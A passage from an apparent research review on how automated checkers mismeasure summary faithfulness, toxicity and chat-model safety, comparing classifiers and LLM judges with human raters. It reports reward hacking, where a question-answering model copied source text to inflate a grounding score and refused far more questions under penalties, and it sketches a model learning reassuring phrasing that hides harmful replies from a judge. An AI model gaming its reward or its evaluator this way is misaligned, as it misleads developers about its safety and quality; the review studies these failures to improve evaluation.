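reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the source entails the summary) − α × log(π_RL ÷ π_SL)

The second part is a KL penalty like the one in OpenAI's Reddit experiment. It keeps the new model (π_RL) close to the original (π_SL). The researchers tried a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2), with different sampling settings. They also trained a model on data from which the entailment checker had removed 40% of the examples.

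For 100 articles, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether the article supported it, whether it covered the important information and whether it was concise.

| Training | Checker: supported | People: supported | People: important | People: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
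| Reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The checker and the people ranked the four models in the same order for faithfulness, and the share of summaries that people judged to be supported doubled with the weak penalty. Together, these results are good evidence that the reward worked.

With the filter, the checker's score rose by 10.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4, less than its margin of error of about 5. The same entailment model filtered the data and graded the result, so some of the apparent gain may have come from errors it made in both steps.

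The checker was also far too lenient, accepting 94.7% of the best model's summaries, while people accepted 56.6%. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28, the model had added a small detail such as a name, number or job title. One summary correctly described a man as the Irish ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job. The checker had accepted most of these summaries, so the reward could not train the model to avoid such additions.

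Copying may explain part of the improvement, because coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0% and there was no trade-off curve for comparison. But the copied passages remained very short, and people found the new summaries more informative and concise, which copying alone would not guarantee. The model often became more faithful by leaving out risky details. In 27 of 60 cases where the checker's verdict changed during training, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a cause. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, left out too much, producing summaries half as long as the references.

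### When the reward taught copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a much worse result in a related task, where a model answers questions using passages from a search. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a checker rated as supported. They write this share as:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Here ρ is the share of sentences the model copied, s_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported. Human annotators of an existing dataset found 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others unsupported. At those rates, a model that copies nothing scores 87.8%, one that copies half its sentences scores about 93%, and one that copies everything scores 98.1%. Copying more therefore raises the score without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

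Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward without a KL penalty raised the share of supported sentences from 87.1% to 98.9%. It also raised the share of copied words from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14. A measure of correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Adding a KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model refused 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%. With a direct penalty for copying, it refused 64.5%.

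Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only supported sentences that the model had written itself, not copied, and that added something to the question. Human annotators found that 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences were unsupported before this training and 24.8% after. The method detects copying by matching runs of at least five words, so a close paraphrase still earns credit.

Combining checkers doesn't ensure that summaries stay useful. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) trained summarizers only on pairs where two checkers agreed about which summary was more faithful. A third checker, AlignScore, rated all the trained models as more faithful, and BART's score on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6. But GPT-4o mini rated the summaries from before this training as better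 overall in seven of eight comparisons, often because they had more detail. The study had no human evaluation, so it doesn't show whether readers would have noticed either change.

Ye and colleagues found that training on people's overall preferences lowered summaries' AlignScore ratings in all three comparisons on Reddit posts, perhaps because people can like a summary without checking every fact in it.

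### Checkers against trained annotators

Checkers have improved, but the best ones still miss many errors. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries by ten language models, found that checkers were only about 50% accurate on its deliberately difficult examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench for OpenAI's o3-mini. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

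Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, took articles from FaithBench and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled 2,044 sentences and found about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, compared with 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The table shows how well several checkers detected the errors.

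| Checker | Errors caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with relevant web pages | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% |

MiniCheck 7B, the checker that Pham and colleagues used as their reward, missed about three-quarters of the errors. The articles were unusually hard because FaithBench had selected ones on which detectors often disagreed, so the checkers may do better on ordinary text. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it was one of five judges that flagged possible mistakes in the students' labels for review, a method adapted from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025).

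These results exclude sentences whose status was unclear. About 9% of all the sentences could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. For example, an article said a golfer had collected six green jackets, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan might call that faithful, while another reader would find no support for it in the article. A checker and a rater can therefore disagree because they allow different amounts of background knowledge.

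### Errors that annotators miss

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which each of five LLM judges flagged at least one unsupported sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in a set from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 40% in AggreFact-Other, a more varied set. An annotator then reviewed some of the sentences that all five judges had flagged and confirmed 10 of 13 as errors in the first set and 22 of 28 in the second. If the second rate holds across AggreFact-Other, roughly three in ten of its "faithful" summaries contain an error. The review was small, however, and the estimate leaves out errors that at least one judge missed.

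Zhang and colleagues suggest that people often judge a summary by its overall impression. If one of three sentences is wrong, the summary is unfaithful under the strict rule, but a rater may still accept it. In AggreFact-Other, the human labels correlated more closely with the average of the sentence scores than with the lowest score, and this held for all five judges that scored the sentences. The evidence was mixed for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Where raters have this bias, a strict checker that catches a real error will appear less accurate because it disagrees with the human label.

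People asked to mark the exact error may still disagree. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same texts, and their F1 agreement was at most 0.34, where 1 would mean they marked the same passages. None of the language models tested reached that level. Judging one sentence at a time may also miss errors, because Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted some sentences in which one of several claims was unsupported.

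## Filtering toxic text out of a language model

Developers often remove abusive text from a language model's training data so that the model will write less of it. They can also screen the model's outputs or steer it away from abuse as it writes. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested all three methods with a toxicity classifier and human raters. The methods reduced toxicity by both measures, but after the strongest interventions, the raters judged that most of the outputs with very high toxicity scores were harmless.

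### The classifier and the prompts

The classifier was Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier learned from comments on Wikipedia and news sites.

The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the standard test of whether a language model writes toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in half. The model continues the first half for up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts score at least 0.5, which counts as toxic. The outputs continue web text rather than a conversation, so they don't show how a chatbot would respond to its users.

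A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and two metrics summarize their scores:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Probability of toxicity** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Both metrics describe the worst of 25 continuations, not a typical one. If each continuation had a 3% chance of scoring above 0.5, the probability of toxicity would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%.

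Gehman and two co-authors checked the Perspective classifier by judging the toxicity of 100 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They agreed with Perspective on 80% of the outputs, compared with 88% for 100 web documents written by people. Nobody had yet tried to make that GPT-2 model less toxic, so the check could not show whether they would agree as often after an intervention.

### Three ways to reduce toxicity

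Welbl and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a large collection of web pages called C4. They tested these methods separately and together:

1. **Training-data filtering.** They removed every document with a Perspective score above a threshold, then trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Every model trained for the same number of steps.
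2. **Output filtering.** The model writes up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepts the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passes, the program returns the one with the lowest score.
3. **Steered decoding.** A method called PPLM uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. As the model writes, PPLM shifts these activations towards less toxic text while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

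Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with much stricter thresholds than the 0.7 to 0.9 they recommend for websites moderating comments, so they also removed many documents that Perspective rated as probably harmless.

| Method | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, other prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
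| Data filter, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Data filter, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Data filter, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Output filtering beat even the strictest data filter and required no new training. Combining the two reduced the probability of toxicity on ordinary prompts to 1%, which left little room for further improvement on this metric.

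### Agreement on averages, disagreement on high scores

For the human evaluation, the researchers prepared 300 continuations, now up to 100 tokens long, for each method or combination. At least three of the 49 annotators rated each continuation, choosing from very toxic, toxic, not toxic and "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting both toxic labels as 1. Because high Perspective scores had become rare, they included extra high-scoring outputs, then weighted the results to compensate.

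Agreement between annotators was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 overall. The instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, news about violence or quoted abuse counted as toxic.

Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together and put the methods in nearly the same order, which is strong agreement at the system level. Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to score the model, but the human raters also confirmed that filtering had made the model less toxic.

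After strong interventions, human raters found that most outputs with automated toxicity scores above 0.75 were harmless. One described a Belgian-style ale and scored 0.90. Another advertised lessons for double bass and bassoon and scored 0.95.

The researchers aimed to draw 15% of each sample, or about 45 outputs, from those scoring 0.75 or above. For the combination of all three methods, they found only three such outputs. The evidence is better for the individual methods, where false positives also became more common as the intervention got stronger.

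After Perspective was used to filter the training data, its correlation with the human raters fell more than a separate classifier's did. Across all scores, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 for the one with the strictest data filter, while that of the classifier used in output filtering fell from 0.59 to 0.54. This supports grading with a different classifier from the one that filtered the data. But the second classifier's correlation was 0.62 when it filtered the outputs itself, so using the same classifier to filter and grade does not always make it less accurate.

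### Why false positives take over

As toxic text becomes rare, false positives can make up most of what a classifier flags. In an invented example, a classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A model writes 100,000 outputs before an intervention, when 10% are toxic, and another 100,000 afterwards, when 0.5% are. Before the intervention, 900 of the 8,900 flagged outputs are false positives, or about 10%. Afterwards, 995 of the 1,395 are, or about 71%.

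| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 10,000 | 500 |
| Toxic and flagged | 8,000 | 400 |
| Harmless but flagged | 900 | 995 |
| All flagged outputs | 8,900 | 1,395 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 29% |

The general formula is:

share of correct flags = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of outputs that are toxic, s is the share of toxic outputs that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The classifier's error rates are the same before and after the intervention. Flags fall by 84% and toxic outputs by 95%, so the classifier correctly shows a large improvement but understates its size.

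Perspective's scale makes high scores easy to misread. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of toxicity there, the same score would mean a 25% chance where 10% of texts are toxic, and about 1.5% where only 0.5% are. This assumes that the three settings differ only in their share of toxic texts. Perspective was also built for comments written by people, so it may make different errors on text from a model.

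In the invented example, 400 toxic outputs and 995 harmless ones are still flagged. The easiest way for a developer to lower the flag count further might be to train the model to avoid whatever words trigger the false flags.

### Text about marginalized groups

Some of those words name groups of people. Welbl and colleagues examined the outputs that scored above 0.5. For the original model, 4.1% of these outputs contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs above 0.5 contained it. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the two models.

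These percentages don't mean that the filtered model mentioned gay people more often, because it had far fewer flagged outputs overall. They also don't mean that all those flags were wrong. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations as a rough check and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

A filter that mistakes such words for abuse also removes harmless text about the people they describe, much as DALL·E 2's filters removed more images of women. To look for this effect, the researchers measured loss, which is higher the worse a model is at predicting the next token. The strictest data filter raised the overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Loss rose by 34% on documents with Perspective scores of 0.5 or more, and by 7% on those below 0.1. Some of that difference is intended, since a model that has seen little abuse should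 predict it badly.

But loss also rose unevenly on Wikipedia sentences about people. The original model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, while the filtered models were worse on text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had predicted that text best.

Loss can miss a serious bias when the filter works on outputs. Suppose an output filter lets through only one in 100 million texts of a kind it rejects. The probability of writing such a text falls by at most that factor, which Welbl and colleagues call ε. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability divided by the number of tokens, n, so it rises by no more than:

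−ln(ε) ÷ n

For a text of 100 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is about 0.18 per token. A filter that blocked almost every text about female actors would therefore barely change the average loss. A large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

The human ratings of writing quality did not reveal the problem either. Raters found the filtered models' outputs about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the original model's. They were not asked whether the model could write about a particular group.

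### A dialect gap that people did not confirm

Perspective also tends to give higher scores to African-American English. It scored 27.9% of the tweets in this dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in both dialects as prompts and compared the continuations. The human scores below include their standard errors.

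| Model and prompt dialect | Perspective: probability of toxicity | Raters: average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Original, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Strictest data filter, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Strictest data filter, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

After filtering, Perspective scores still showed a gap between the dialects, but human ratings did not. Welbl and colleagues treat this as a warning against relying on automated evaluation alone. The human ratings are weak evidence that the gap was false, because each dialect's score comes from only 100 continuations. The difference between the two scores is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, so the true difference could plausibly be between −0.12 and 0.08.

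The columns also measure different things. A Perspective score of 0.22 means that 22% of prompts led to at least one flagged output in 25 attempts, while the raters' scores are averages over single outputs. If every output were equally likely to be flagged, scores of 0.22 and 0.14 would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of single outputs were flagged. The real rates are probably higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but 100 outputs per dialect are too few to detect a gap of that size.

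Research on the labels used to train classifiers gives better evidence of dialect bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Human labels can therefore be the source of a classifier's bias.

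Welbl and colleagues gave their raters no such information. They reasoned that a language model has no identity of its own, so it should not use slurs that a group has reclaimed. This standard is defensible for a model's outputs, but it would be wrong for deciding whose writing to remove from the training data.

### The same side effects in GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm with a different model and a wider range of methods. They tested four methods on GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, output filtering, PPLM, and GeDi, which uses a second language model to steer the first.

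The researchers measured perplexity, another score for how badly a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times as high with very strong GeDi steering.

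Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare each method's continuations with those of the original model, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found the outputs of all four methods less toxic. But the outputs were also worse, especially for prompts in African-American English, where every method tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's outputs for staying on topic only half as often in that dialect as in White-aligned English.

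Xu and colleagues' raters saw a loss of quality that Welbl and colleagues' raters had not. The two studies used different methods and asked different questions. Xu and colleagues showed two continuations side by side, which makes small differences easier to notice. They also reported results separately for each dialect, and an average over all prompts would have hidden much of the harm. The study is small, however, and some of the loss in quality came from training the detoxification methods on website comments and testing them on tweets.

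The size of the side effect depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions for each of the four groups they compared, which were men and women from Western and post-colonial backgrounds. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women but 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

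This doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Stranisci and Hardmeier's version of the Perspective filter removed about one mention in 900, while Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter removed 15% of all documents. Counting named people also wouldn't detect the loss of a dialect or of words such as "gay".

### When more toxic data led to lower scores

Most developers now train a model further before releasing it, so a filter's effect on the original model may not last. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then reduced the models' toxicity by steering their activations or by further training.

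The table shows average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100, for 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Later intervention | C4 only | C4 with 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Without further changes, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but after steering or DPO it was less toxic. Li and colleagues found that it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. This fits a smaller result from Welbl and colleagues, whose toxicity classifier was slightly less accurate when it used a filtered model's activations.

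An ablation that stopped after the first stage of training would have favoured the cleaner data, but including the later stage would have reversed that result. However, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text more for the model trained on toxic data. The study also scored the outputs only with Perspective. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether people would see the same reversal, or whether steering mostly removed the words that Perspective detects.

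### Scores from different years

Perspective has changed over time, often without announcement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark. The scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. For a detoxification method published only months earlier, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

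A developer who compared a new filtered model's score with an old model's published score could therefore find an improvement even if the filter had done nothing. Welbl and colleagues took their GPT-2 results from the 2020 study, so their claim of a sixfold improvement over the best earlier method on toxic prompts may partly reflect changes in the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring the old outputs alongside the new ones.

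Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but not use it to score new outputs.

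No single tool has replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives:

- **Detoxify** is free to download, so a researcher can keep using the same version. But it learned from Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it may flag swearing regardless of the author's intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free to use, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.
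- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are downloadable language models that follow a written policy. Their results depend on the wording of that policy, so researchers need to publish it with their scores.

For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers trained their own toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. A fixed percentage is simple to apply, but it removes harmless text in any language where less than 5% of documents are toxic.

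Using several classifiers can show whether a result depends on one of them. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) tested ways of selecting training examples and scored the resulting models' outputs with four classifiers. The main comparisons came out the same with all four. But two of the classifiers were trained on the same set of Jigsaw comments, so they could share some of its errors.

General-purpose language models can also score toxicity, but they have a dialect bias too. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African-American English, keeping the meaning the same. Of 19 models from nine organizations, 18 were more likely to call the African-American English versions toxic, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. The set of messages is small, but each pair differs only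 in dialect, so content cannot explain the gap.

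## Grading the safety of chat models with other models

Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective look for abusive wording, but a chat model can give dangerous help in polite language. Researchers therefore test chat models by sending them harmful requests and checking whether they comply. Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers usually have an LLM judge them.

### From a set of requests to a rate

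HarmBench, a widely used test, has 400 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, copyright and misinformation. The model replies to each request. The judge then reads the request and the reply and labels the reply harmful or not harmful. The share of harmful replies is the main result, and developers compare it before and after safety training.

As with toxicity filters, the same model sometimes selects the training data and grades the result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o mini for both steps. However, all the training methods it compared used the same selected examples, which makes the comparison fairer.

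### Keywords, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest judge searches each reply for listed phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of them and as compliance otherwise. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared this method with a trained classifier and a prompted general model on 200 replies from 32 models. People judged 94 of the replies to be refusals. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

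| Judge | Refusals found (of 94) | Other replies called refusals (of 106) | Refusal rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| Trained classifier | 87 | 13 | 50% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 43% |

The true rate was 47%. Keyword matching missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. If safety training taught a model to decline in its own words instead of stock phrases, keyword matching would make the model look less safe.

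A trained classifier learns its definition of harm from the labelled examples in its training data. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), most models fine-tuned on human labels for that test scored above 80% for agreement with people. Two general-purpose safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, scored 40.8% and 37.2%. The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had seen labelled replies to every request in the test.

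A prompted general model can apply any policy that a developer writes down, but its verdicts depend on the wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of the judge instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same replies. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking stayed there, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. Wording mattered most for copyright requests, where the range was 39.6 points. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if the judge and its instructions stay the same. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

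### Judges close to chance

Developers often justify a judge by its high agreement with people on a standard set of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined whether this agreement holds when the method of provoking harmful replies, the model or defence under test, or the type of harm changes. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests, five methods of provoking replies and four open models. They tested no defences, so their evidence on changes of model or defence comes only from differences between models.

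People scored 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. A reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers compared four judges with the human labels on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. HarmBench's classifier was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests, and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

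A badly chosen threshold can make a judge look worse than it is, so the researchers also calculated AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. When the judge JailJudge graded replies from Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method used to provoke the replies. Judges' scores also had no consistent correlation with the human ratings from 1 to 5, and averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation.

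These near-chance results may not hold on every safety test, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, of which 800 are plain refusals. A judge that labels all 800 correctly and guesses on the rest would be about 90% accurate overall, but only about 50% accurate in a study of the other 200. The selection also means the study cannot measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

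Errors on flagged replies still matter, because the harmful-response rate counts those replies as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. (The paper assigns its percentages to the opposite groups, but its remark that low scores were most common supports this reading.) In one comparison of methods for provoking harmful replies, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

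Many tests contribute to this problem by counting a request as a safety failure if the judge flags any one of several replies. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies to one request will produce at least one false flag 63% of the time.

### How style changes a score

A defence can change how a model writes as well as what it reveals. The retrained model may add warnings, change its tone or answer less directly. If the judge relies partly on those features, its error rate changes, and the model's score can improve even though its replies are just as dangerous as before.

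Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested the effect of style directly. They had a language model rewrite 100 replies, 50 of them harmful, in the style of a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed with all the original labels. The table, calculated from the published error rates, shows how four judges classified the original and rewritten replies.

| Judge | Flagged, original | Flagged, story | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, story |
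|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55 | 39 | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 58 | 2 | 1 |

A developer using the HarmBench classifier would have reported a 16-point drop in harmful replies, although only the style had changed. With Llama Guard 3, the reported rate would have risen slightly. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all four judges a little more accurate, so a change of style does not always hide harm. The sample is small, and the new style came from a rewriting model, not from safety training.

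Some defences change the output much more. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to respond to dangerous requests with incoherent text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such text may make judges even less reliable, but does not test this.

### Regulated advice and rewritten requests

Some subjects are also harder for judges than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used six judges to grade GPT-4o mini's replies to two sets of requests. One set had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other had 56 requests involving more obvious harms such as violence and crime.

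The judges' safety verdicts on the English replies had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the obvious harms and −0.04 for the advice, which is no better than chance. The judges still gave matching verdicts on the advice 74% of the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. This disagreement is about policy, and a more precise definition of safety might resolve much of it.

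Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English original of one reply safe but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. The study had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. Low consistency still limits accuracy, because opposite verdicts on the same reply cannot both be right.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited seven judges in Chinese. Four chat models answered 538 plain requests and 8,877 rewritten versions that made the harmful intent harder to recognise. The table shows four judges' results on the replies to rewritten requests. Its last column combines each judge's error rates with the number of replies whose reference label is "unsafe".

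| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |

According to the reference labels, the rate was 20%. Most judges were also less accurate on rewritten requests than on plain ones. Disagreement with the reference labels rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm category. For two types of rewriting, every judge missed more than 70% of the unsafe replies.

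Three language models assigned a reference label to each reply, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and human experts checked samples. The labels follow a strict policy. For example, one model accurately translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures, and the reply is labelled "unsafe" because the model added no health warning. YuFeng-XGuard classified the translation as safe, and many readers would agree.

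YuFeng-XGuard's rate of 23% is close to the reference rate because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It missed about 2,600 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 3,500 safe ones.

### What matching totals show

A study of fine-tuning found a similarly close match between an LLM judge and people. Hoping to make three small open models safer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained them to imitate the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. But on a separate test of 3,150 requests, GPT-4o's ratings showed the share of unsafe replies rising from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B. Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen3 but not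 for Llama.

To check the judge, people labelled 300 replies from the fine-tuned models, ten for each model in each language. They called 136 unsafe, and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The study reports only these totals, which are compatible with very different levels of agreement on single replies:

| Possible case | Unsafe according to both | Only people | Only the judge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
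| As much overlap as possible | 136 | 0 | 14 | 95% |
| Unrelated verdicts | 68 | 68 | 82 | 50% |
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 136 | 150 | 5% |

The truth is probably near the top row, since GPT-4o agreed with people on 94% of replies in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, although that study compared only their judgments about refusals. The totals alone aren't enough to confirm this. A developer who wanted to use GPT-4o to block individual replies would need an item-by-item comparison, which is missing here.

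Totals are more useful for checking a rate. The judge, GPT-4o, had 14 more false positives than misses, so it overstated the unsafe share of this sample by about 5 percentage points. Its net error may be different on the full test, where it called about 15% of the fine-tuned models' replies unsafe, compared with half of this sample.

The human check also included no replies from before the fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether the judge's error changed. For Gemma, the error would have had to shift by almost 17 points to produce the whole increase, which is unlikely. For Qwen, a shift of less than 3 points would be enough. Repeating the training doesn't rule this out, because the judge could make the same mistake every time.

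### An apparent safety gain from unequal error

Suppose a developer trains a model to be safer and tests it on 1,000 requests before and after. Harmful replies rise from 200 to 250, but the model also learns to begin its replies with a reassuring sentence about safety, which makes the judge model less likely to flag harmful ones.
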